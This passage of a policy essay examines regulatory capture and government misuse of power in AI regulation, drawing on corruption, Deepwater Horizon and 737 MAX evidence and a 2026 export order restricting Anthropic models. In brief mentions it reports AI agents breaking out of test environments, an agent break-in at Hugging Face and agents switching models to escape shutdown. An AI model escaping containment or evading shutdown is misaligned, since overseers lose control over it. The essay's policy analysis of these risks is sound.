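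People who accuse others of regulatory capture may have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some talk about capture, particularly when companies and investors benefit from accusing others. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, which profits from young companies that new rules might burden. Neither his background nor Anthropic's revenue makes their arguments wrong.

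Both charges can be true of the same company at once. A developer may want light rules on training a model, which it does itself, and heavy rules on using one, which its customers do. A policy executive at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that capture could, for example, shift the regulatory burden in this way, from developers to the companies that deploy their models. We should generally expect a self-interested company to oppose rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and to support rules that cost its rivals more.

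### Telling sincere advocacy from self-interest

An executive's request for safety rules is weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company could make the same request. A company's choices when safety conflicts with profit are better evidence.

One test of whether a company wants the regulation it supports in public is whether it also supports it in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Records of meetings, draft amendments and the positions of a company's trade associations would help outsiders to check. They could show, for example, that a company praises a bill on its website while paying an association to defeat it.

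Another is what the company gives up. By Amodei's account, holding back the Mythos models probably reduced Anthropic's lead. But a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a cynical company would be less likely to make it. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. A sincere company would delay a model in this situation 80% of the time, and a cynical one 40% of the time, because the delay also brings good publicity. After seeing the delay, we should raise the chance of sincerity from 50% to about 67%, which is a real change but far from proof. If the publicity were so valuable that both kinds of company would delay equally often, we would have learned nothing.

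An executive's warnings are also more believable if he gave them before he had a company to protect than if he began after his company took the lead. The best evidence would probably come from offering the company a version of the rule that protected the public equally well but removed the company's advantage over rivals. For example, the government could pay for smaller developers' audits or let them use a public testing service. A company that cared mostly about safety would have little reason to object to this version, so an objection would suggest that it wanted a barrier to competitors.

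Many executives presumably have both motives and couldn't say which is stronger. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that people with more self-interested goals could, sometimes by accident, distort the positions of coworkers who sincerely supported regulation.

### When a self-serving rule is a good rule

Even if we knew a company's motives perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether its proposal was good. In a story economists call "bootleggers and Baptists", Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold alcohol illegally and wanted legal shops closed. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere concerns could help companies win rules that suit them. The story is a good warning about coalitions, but whether shops should close on Sundays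 depends on all the effects of closing them, and the bootleggers' profits are only one of those effects.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues how a large company might try to turn its existing practices into law. The company would avoid new costs, while its competitors would have to spend money to match those practices. This is clearly self-serving, but it might also be what the public needs. A law that brings every developer up to the standard of the best one could prevent a lot of harm, since a single careless developer can release a system with a dangerous ability. The law would be bad if the best company's practices weren't good enough, because every developer could then cite it as a reason to do no more.

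Suppose a leading developer sponsors a rule that prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year and costs customers and smaller rivals $300 million a year. The public is $700 million a year better off than with no rule, whatever the sponsor's reasons. But if a version with help for smaller developers would prevent the same harm at a cost of $100 million a year, the sponsor's version wastes $200 million a year. Knowing that the sponsor stands to gain helps legislators decide which clauses to examine first.

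Whether this counts as capture depends on what we compare the rule with. Policy has moved away from the public interest if the alternative was the better version, but towards it if the alternative was no rule. Carpenter and Moss call it weak capture when an industry's influence makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing, and strong capture when the influence does so much damage that the public would be better off without the regulation. Only strong capture supports the claim that regulation makes nobody safer. To show it, a critic has to estimate what would have happened without a regulator, and none of these studies of AI policy includes such an estimate.

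## Do safety rules still work when regulators are captured or corrupt?

AI rules are too new for anyone to count the deaths they have prevented or caused. Builders, mine owners, oil companies and aircraft makers have worked under safety rules for decades, and some of their regulators took bribes or did favors for the companies they inspected. These industries' records offer some evidence of how many more people die when officials ignore violations, and whether the rules still protect anyone.

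### Corruption and deaths

In 2010 a magnitude 7 earthquake in Haiti killed tens of thousands of people, while one of the same magnitude in New Zealand killed nobody. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, blame poor building practices for most of the damage in disasters like Haiti's. Corrupt builders can hide bad work because each stage of construction covers the one before. If an inspector takes a bribe to overlook missing steel, concrete will soon cover the gap.

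Ambraseys and Bilham found that about 83% of people killed by collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous 30 years were in countries more corrupt than expected for their income. They adjusted for income because poor countries tend to be more corrupt. They measured corruption with an index that combines surveys of how common bribery seems to be.

This figure is less informative than it looks, because if those countries also had 75% of the people who live in earthquake zones, their 83% share of the deaths would be unremarkable. Ambraseys and Bilham admit that they can't fully separate corruption from poverty, which also leads to weak buildings. They also had to assume that corruption was about the same before the index began in 1995 as it was afterward, because a building's strength depends on how honest officials were when it was built.

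In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang counted 1,332 worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, and unconnected ones had 0.024. In a workforce of 50,000, that is about four deaths a year compared with about one.

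Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, but after adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate two to three times as high. The pattern also held within individual companies as connected executives joined and left. Newspapers reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at others in years without a fatal accident, but the rates were the same in years with one. This suggests that connections deter inspectors only until someone dies. The study's main weakness is that companies choose their executives, and a company that plans to cut corners may be more likely to hire a former mayor. In that case, the connection would not be the only cause of the extra deaths.

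Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, studied a change in who supervised China's largest state coal mines. In 1998 the central government handed the mines, and responsibility for their safety, to the provinces, but it took safety supervision back in 2001. During the three years of provincial control, deaths per million tons of coal across 22 provinces rose by about half their usual average.

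The increase was much larger where the vice-governor in charge of safety had been born in the province. Jia and Nie expected these officials to find it easier to make secret deals with mine managers because they were more likely to trust each other. During provincial control, the death rate was about twice as high under vice-governors born in the province as under others, but there was no clear difference before 1998 or after 2001.

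Jia and Nie observed only the governors' birthplaces, not the deals themselves. The provinces also began to collect the mines' taxes in 1998, so even an official who never took a bribe had a reason to favor production over safety. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), more cautiously describes provincial control as "correlated" with the increase. But such deals did happen. After a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County in 2001, local officials helped the owner hide the accident. The head of the county had taken about $410,000 in bribes over two years.

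All three studies suggest that rules protect people less when officials have reasons to ignore violations. This is a serious problem for regulation, but it is also hard to reconcile with the premise that it makes no difference which fallible person makes a decision. More miners died in the Chinese mines after their supervisors changed, even though the coal was the same and the safety law was much the same.

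None of the studies compares a corrupt regulator with no regulator, but Fisman and Wang's results offer an indirect answer. If connections are dangerous because they let a company escape the safety rules, the rules must be protecting workers at companies without connections, even though the same officials oversee both.

Officials' incentives also seem to matter. Some Chinese provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" laws, which denied promotion to officials whose regions had too many workplace deaths. Fisman and Wang found that death rates then fell, mostly at politically connected companies. The laws' true effect may have been smaller, because provinces chose when to pass them and the laws gave officials a reason to hide deaths.

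### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, soon became a standard example of a bad regulator. *Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the website third-bit, calls it a textbook case and goes straight from the explosion to gifts, illegal payments and rubber-stamped inspections. The official investigations give much less reason to connect the misconduct with the explosion.

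According to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), inspectors at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and places in shooting contests from oil and gas companies. Two of them flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with a manager from an offshore company. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." In 2008 another inspected Island Operating's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company, and he later took the job. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

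But the investigators completed their report on 31 March 2010, three weeks before the explosion, so they can't have been looking for its causes. They investigated one of the agency's five Gulf districts, and a different district, New Orleans, handled the Macondo well. Most of the gifts also dated from before 2007, when the agency fired a senior supervisor for accepting one.

According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the presidential commission traced the disaster's immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. The cement meant to seal the bottom of the well had a flawed design. The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaked in. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the companies went ahead even though several repeats of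 this test indicated that the seal had failed.

The government's clearest contribution to the disaster was a gap in its rules. No regulation required a negative-pressure test or set detailed requirements for testing the cement, according to the commission report's section on regulatory failures, reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The companies were in effect unregulated on the question that mattered most that day, and even an inspector who had never accepted a gift would have had no rule to enforce.

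The commission didn't blame the agency alone for this gap, but it did find a conflict of interest, because the agency both policed safety and collected the government's revenue from offshore leases and oil production. *Blame to go around*, in Safety and Health magazine, quotes the commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Chinese provinces had a similar conflict when they collected taxes from the mines they supervised. This flaw in the agency's design explains the weak drilling rules better than a football trip does. But a critic would also have to show that the companies had worked to keep the missing rule out before calling its absence a result of capture.

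### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty sensor made it seem that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe in 2017.

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of its checking. At Boeing, engineers on the company's payroll could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. On the 737 MAX, the delegated work included judging whether the flight controls met safety standards and how dangerous an MCAS failure would be.

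Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to such a failure within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some engineers acting for the FAA knew about this test, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, extending it from unusual high-speed maneuvers to low speeds and allowing it to move the tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

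The FAA had kept the decision about pilot training, but it depended on Boeing for the facts. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the agency's training report left out the software, and so did manuals for American airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it.

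An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that delegating certification work to manufacturers doesn't have to make planes less safe, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, to assess it independently. The FAA was supposed to check Boeing's work, but it mostly accepted Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

Missing information explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Officials knew about the danger but misjudged how quickly they had to act. They let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash killed 157 people.

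### Random inspections in California

Disasters are a poor guide to what regulators usually achieve, because investigators rarely study wells that don't explode. Inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones makes inspections look harmful. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so comparing the same workplace before and after a visit makes inspections look more effective than they are.

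California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for some of its inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fall by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true decline in injuries could have been as small as about 2% or larger than 15%.

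The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often order companies to keep fuller logs, so a successful inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, after the federal government imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled.

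The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or credit ratings. About 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. Levine (2012) gave ranges for these estimates in testimony to Congress. The range for employment runs from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The range for sales runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%, which is too wide to rule out a real cost to business.

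Levine called the research a randomized trial, but the US Department of Labor disagreed in a review under the same title. The researchers didn't have the full list from which the agency had drawn the inspected workplaces, so they had to find their own comparison group. Some companies in that group may have been randomly selected for inspection but never inspected, because inspectors had some discretion over whom they visited. The department rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

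Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes a larger study, which used a lottery to assign federal inspections among 13,251 of the country's most dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400 and reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 per workplace, over roughly four years. The government therefore spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting employers' costs. But if inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, calls the evidence suggestive rather than strong.

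*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later analysis of the same program, estimated a 9% reduction in injuries over five years. It also found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. The regulator was therefore far from perfect but probably still useful.

Some older studies found no benefit from inspections, including one in 1979 by Kip Viscusi, who later co-wrote the article on regulators' biases. Those studies could not use random selection, and most of the recent research has found that inspections reduce at least some injuries.

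The California and federal results are good evidence that regulation by ordinary, fallible officials can protect people. They are weaker evidence about captured or corrupt officials, because nobody has shown that these agencies were either. The lower death rates at politically unconnected Chinese companies still come closest to showing whether safety rules work under such officials.

### Eighty years of airline regulation

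Commercial flying has become far safer under regulators who were often close to the industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack was about 1 in 350,000 per boarding from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, it was about 1 in 13.7 million, roughly 39 times lower.

Regulators weren't responsible for the whole improvement. Jet engines became more reliable, and pilots got better weather forecasts, navigation and collision warnings. Airlines and manufacturers also had their own reasons to prevent crashes, since fear of crashes reduces ticket sales. Some of the technology spread because regulators required it, so it's hard to separate the effects of technology from those of regulation.

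Comparing countries helps a little, because airlines worldwide fly the same Boeing and Airbus models. Barnett and Reig Torra found that flying was much more dangerous in some groups of countries than in others, so better aircraft can't be the only reason for the improvement in safety. But countries with weak regulators often have less experienced crews and worse airports too. The airline record shows that a regulator with serious faults can oversee a very safe industry, but not how much of that safety the regulator produced.

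### When approval does harm

A weakened rule can still be better than none. Suppose a safety rule would prevent 100 deaths a year if officials enforced it honestly, but bribery lets half the companies ignore it. If the other half still comply, the rule may prevent about 50. The rule makes people less safe only if it also causes harm in some other way, for example if people who trust the regulator stop taking their own precautions.

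The MMS gave "safe awards" to the companies with the fewest violations and penalties in each district, and the companies used the awards in their marketing. Island Operating won the award for the Lake Charles district in 2004, during the years when inspectors in that office were accepting gifts from the companies they inspected. The investigators didn't establish that anyone had fixed the award. But if inspectors don't report violations by their friends, a company's low violation count may reflect those friendships rather than its safety.

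Buyers who rely on a label like that may be worse off than if it didn't exist. In the earlier example, developers without a regulator released two dangerous models. Suppose customers' own tests would have prevented a quarter of the harm from each, leaving as much harm as 1.5 untested models would do. A captured regulator stops a fifth of the dangerous models, which leaves 1.6, but customers see the official approval and stop testing, so the harm rises from 1.5 to 1.6. If customers cut their testing by only half, the total would be about 1.4, and the captured regulator would still be worth having.

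A regulator does net harm when it displaces more checking than it adds. This is most likely when approval is easy to get, looks impressive and replaces checks that worked. Fisman and Wang mention an experiment in India in which people offered money to get a driver's license quickly did get one sooner, probably through bribes, and then did badly on a driving test. An employer would do better to watch applicants drive than to rely on such a license.

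Other regulators can also trust an approval too much. Aviation authorities around the world generally accept much of the FAA's work when they approve an American plane. This saves effort when the FAA is right, but with the 737 MAX it let the FAA's mistake spread to many countries. After the second crash, China and others grounded the plane without waiting for the FAA.

Approval can also do harm when the law makes it a shield against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the most demanding form of federal approval for medical devices blocks most state-law claims that an approved device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court refused to give drug makers similar protection over their warning labels. Legislators can decide whether approval protects a company in this way.

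Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage, and a $6 million precaution would remove the risk. If victims can sue, the developer's expected loss without the precaution is $10 million, so it pays for the precaution. If a regulator's approval blocks the lawsuits, the developer saves $6 million by skipping the precaution, unless the regulator requires it. A competent regulator would require it, but a captured one might not, and then neither lawsuits nor regulation would protect the public.

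### What carries over to AI

The California study could detect a 9% improvement because workplace injuries are common and the researchers had hundreds of workplaces to compare. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and the worst accidents people fear from AI haven't happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% a year without a regulator and 1% with a good one, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 10 years would be 82% without the regulator and 90% with it. Since a safe decade would be likely either way, it would be almost no evidence about whether the regulator had helped.

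A useless regulator could easily take credit for that safe decade. Similarly, the offshore drilling industry and the government had gone years without a major accident and, in the commission's words, "succumbed to a false sense of security."

Capturing a single regulatory decision could also do more harm in AI. A bribed inspector at one small factory mainly endangers the people who work there. Suppose four frontier developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth, more careless one has a 4% chance. A regulator that halved the risk at all five would reduce the total from about 8% to 4%. If the careless company had friends in government and escaped the rules, the total would be about 6%, which is still better than no regulation but loses half the benefit.

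A regulator can measure smaller, more frequent events. AI agents broke out of their test environments several times in 2026, and similar near misses could serve the same purpose as injury claims did in California. The reports would need careful interpretation, because the recorded number would also rise if a regulator made companies look harder for such events.

The 737 MAX is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, because in both industries a few companies make a complicated product that they understand much better than the regulator does. An AI model can also change after its first safety assessment, as MCAS did. A developer might test a model as a chatbot, then let it run programs or use the internet, and the original results could then be badly out of date. The regulator would need to hear about such changes directly, and its approval would have to lapse until someone tested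 the new version.

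## When the government misuses its power to regulate

The offshore inspectors and Chinese vice-governors made people less safe by being lenient with companies. A regulator can also do harm by obeying the politicians above it. A president who wanted a developer to stop criticizing him, or to help with a surveillance program, could have the regulator find a safety problem in the developer's next model. Better tests and bans on owning shares would do little to prevent this, since skilled examiners who take no money from anyone might still follow orders.

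Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls government misuse of regulation the inverse of capture and says proposals for governing AI rarely confront it. His own proposal borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would report dangerous abilities and security failures in their internal models to a government coordinator. A government could use such a system to monitor companies' abilities under the guise of safety, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand backdoors in their products, or punish companies that had fallen out of favor. Mehta considers this a serious limitation of any system with a central coordinator, including his.

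### How a safety power becomes a threat

Coercion is easiest when officials have broad discretion. Suppose the law lets a regulator suspend any model that has a jailbreak, a way to get around its safeguards. If no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, as Anthropic suspects, the regulator could suspend any model on the market and can choose which company to punish.

Keeping the evidence secret hides why officials singled out one model. If they have to publish their test results, other researchers can check whether rival models fail the same test. Officials who only have to cite national security may not need results at all. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak would help criminals, but it also protects officials who have no evidence.

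A government can also pressure an industry more easily when it has few companies. To get something from the country's restaurants, it would have to threaten thousands of owners. It can write privately to the handful of frontier developers, and if it punishes one for refusing, the others will notice.

Finally, the penalty has to hurt the developer before a court can rule. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $20 million a day in sales it can never recover. Officials offer to lift it if the developer accepts a demand that would cost $200 million. The developer has an 80% chance of winning in court. Fighting costs $20 million for each day the court takes, plus an expected $40 million for the 20% chance that the developer loses and has to accept the demand anyway. Fighting is therefore cheaper than giving in only if the court rules in less than eight days. If the court takes three months, the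 lost sales come to $1.8 billion, so the developer should give in even if it is certain that the court would overturn the suspension.

### The June order

Officials had most of these advantages in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is much harder to establish whether they misused those advantages.

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government before release. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, came out a week later. Amazon told the government it had found a jailbreak that gave Fable abilities like those of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

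Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a license, but he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The document was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

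Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

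Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including a Canadian working in Anthropic's own office. It also isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who types a question never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department itself advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

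The government could point out that a foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a rival model, so access can give away some of what makes the original valuable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known.

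Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office elsewhere in the department. He also said no other department had needed to approve the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, so the order, which took a model away from customers worldwide, had fewer checks than an ordinary sale abroad.

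*In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, The Executive Brief's summary of press accounts, reports that officials said they had first tried in several tense calls to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic disputes some details of the officials' account.

In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing information (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know which tests he had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would get the restrictions lifted and who would decide.

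Lutnick ended the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Fable 5 then returned to general use, while Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group of American organizations.

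The suspension lasted 18 days. At the invented rate of $20 million a day, that would be $360 million in lost sales. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department lifted it a week later. Anyone relying on the courts to correct a mistaken or malicious order would have waited longer than the order lasted.

### Safety or politics?

Anthropic was already in a serious dispute with the administration. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally labeled the company a supply chain risk. News Anyway reports that the government generally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and had reportedly never publicly applied it to an American company before. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend it, but a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction.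 Judges usually grant one only if they think the challenger is likely to win, but it isn't a final ruling, and the suit was still open in July.

Just Security notes that this history led some people to suspect that the Commerce Department was singling Anthropic out. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* describes Amodei as a target of the administration because of his views on AI safety and his support for Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. Another co-founder, Tom Brown, reportedly replaced him as lead negotiator. It shouldn't have mattered which co-founder negotiated if the danger came from the model.

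But there is also evidence of a real safety concern. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to worry that didn't come from a politician. The White House had also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, so Anthropic wasn't the only company affected. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, it's a little surprising that they gave the model back so soon, unless the company conceded something in private.

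Just Security suggested that the department could end speculation about its motives by publicly explaining the threat and the steps that would resolve it. The negotiations ended without such an explanation.

The order also gave the government influence over companies that never received one. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. That process is still officially voluntary, but a developer that has watched a rival lose its newest products for 18 days will probably hesitate to decline. OpenAI accepted the limits on its own model but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default."

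### Regulation by presidents

The June order is part of a wider change in how American governments regulate. In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents increasingly make economic rules themselves instead of waiting for Congress or leaving the work to agencies. Joe Biden set rules for AI developers this way, and in his first term Donald Trump restricted the technology that telecommunications companies could buy and sell.

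A president who regulates like this faces fewer obstacles than an agency. The Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies make rules, doesn't apply to presidents, and they can skip the usual consultation between departments. Courts also defer to them more, especially on foreign affairs and national security. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the results are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

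Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this description to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish presidential regulation from what agencies do, and the order to Anthropic came from a department using powers Congress had given it. But the department did rely on national security and skip the usual consultation.

Their explanation for the trend is a problem for opponents of an AI statute. They attribute it partly to deadlock in Congress and partly to the Supreme Court making ambitious agency rules harder to defend, which makes a president's own powers more attractive. If Congress passes no AI law and courts strike down whatever agencies do without one, a president who is worried about a model, or angry with its developer, will still have the powers with the fewest checks.

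### Who switches off what, and on what proof?

Proposals for AI "kill switches" would give governments a more direct power over developers. Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen ask who would use a switch, on what and when. The bills in Congress differ on these questions.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of Homeland Security, together with other federal agencies, order an intervention when there is a catastrophic danger. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) contrasts this with Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a switch but leave it mainly with the developer. Kennedy's bill would give officials less power to abuse, but it would rely on a company to stop its own product while its competitors keep selling theirs. The secretary has no product to protect, but the president can fire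 the secretary for refusing an improper request.

The scope of a shutdown power matters as much as who controls it. The House bill allows gradual steps, such as slowing a system down or restricting its access before stopping it completely. In June, officials had a much cruder tool, which also cut off American customers because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners at short notice.

An order aimed at a company's model might also miss the dangerous system. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, explains that an AI agent combines a model with a harness, a small program that feeds it tasks and connects it to tools. If one company's model is shut down, the harness can switch to another company's. Nguyen thinks that only turning off the whole internet would guarantee a shutdown. That claim is too strong, because a developer can cut off an agent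 that depends on an unreleased model running on the developer's own computers, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. But once an agent can use any of several models, shutting down one of them could cost a company most of its income and still leave the agent running, which would make the power better suited to coercion than to safety.

The hardest question is how much proof a government should need before it shuts down an AI system. A government that waits until the system has done serious damage will have good evidence but may be too late. If it can act on a prediction, it only has to show that the system might do such damage, which is true of almost any capable model. Public fear could lower the standard further, because worried voters may not ask for much evidence before they support a shutdown. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September poll in which six in 10 American adults saw at least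 a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

### If a power can be abused, should it exist?

A government could abuse any of these powers, but that doesn't mean none of them should exist. Police can arrest a president's critics and tax officials can audit them, and most people respond by demanding warrants and appeals, not the abolition of either agency. Someone who argues that the government should not have such a power over AI at all has to show that the likely abuse outweighs the harm the power would prevent, and that a government without the power would have no equally good way to commit the same abuse.

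That second point is difficult to show for American AI companies. Anthropic switched off its models to comply with an order under an export law, and the Defense Department applied the supply chain label through its power over what it buys. Congress hadn't passed an AI safety statute when either happened. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. So a critic who opposes an AI statute because governments abuse power is defending a situation in which officials already have that power and few rules limit it.

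A well-written statute could make abuse harder. Suppose it let officials suspend a model only if the model gave users a dangerous ability that no other public model offered. In June, Anthropic complained on its website that rival models could do the same things. Under this statute, that claim would have been a legal defense. If officials also had to publish their reasons and give any dangerous details to a judge in private, suspending a model without evidence would be much riskier for them.

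A quick appeal would weaken the threat. If a court had to rule within a week, the developer in the earlier example would lose $140 million in sales and face the same expected loss of $40 million from a possible defeat. Fighting would then cost an expected $180 million, which is less than the $200 million demand. The public would give up little safety, because the suspension could still take effect immediately, before the court reviewed it.

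But grounds defined narrowly enough to prevent every abuse would probably also prevent some justified orders. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics of a draft bill Anthropic shared with lawmakers thought its standard for blocking a model was so high that officials might never meet it.

The statute would also have to replace the older powers. If Congress wrote a careful procedure for suspending models but left export controls available for the same purpose, an official without good evidence would avoid the procedure by sending another confidential letter. Congress can't simply exempt AI from export controls, since there are good reasons to stop a company from sending a dangerous model's weights to a hostile army. But it could require officials to use the new procedure whenever they want to stop a release or cut off ordinary customers.

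The Commerce Department could start without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control based on technical criteria that apply to every developer's models. A public threshold would make it harder to single out one company. But Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." Officials who can act by private letter also have little reason to want a rule that would bind them as well as companies.

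### What the next government inherits

The best reply to this case for a statute is that it would give a new AI agency powers as well as limits. In June, officials depended on a tip from Amazon and on Anthropic's willingness to switch off its own models. With inspectors in every company and a stream of incident reports, an agency would know far more about which threats would hurt each company most, and it would have its own shutdown power. A later president could replace the agency's director and keep everything else.

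Mehta warns that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily, and would not have to change its structure. In his American version, the reports would go to Kessler's bureau, which was responsible for the June order, though he offers this as a hypothesis to test. He recommends building in protections from the start. The law would forbid officials to use safety reports for other purposes, and the reports would leave out model weights and customers' data. Companies could challenge major decisions in court, and the system would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

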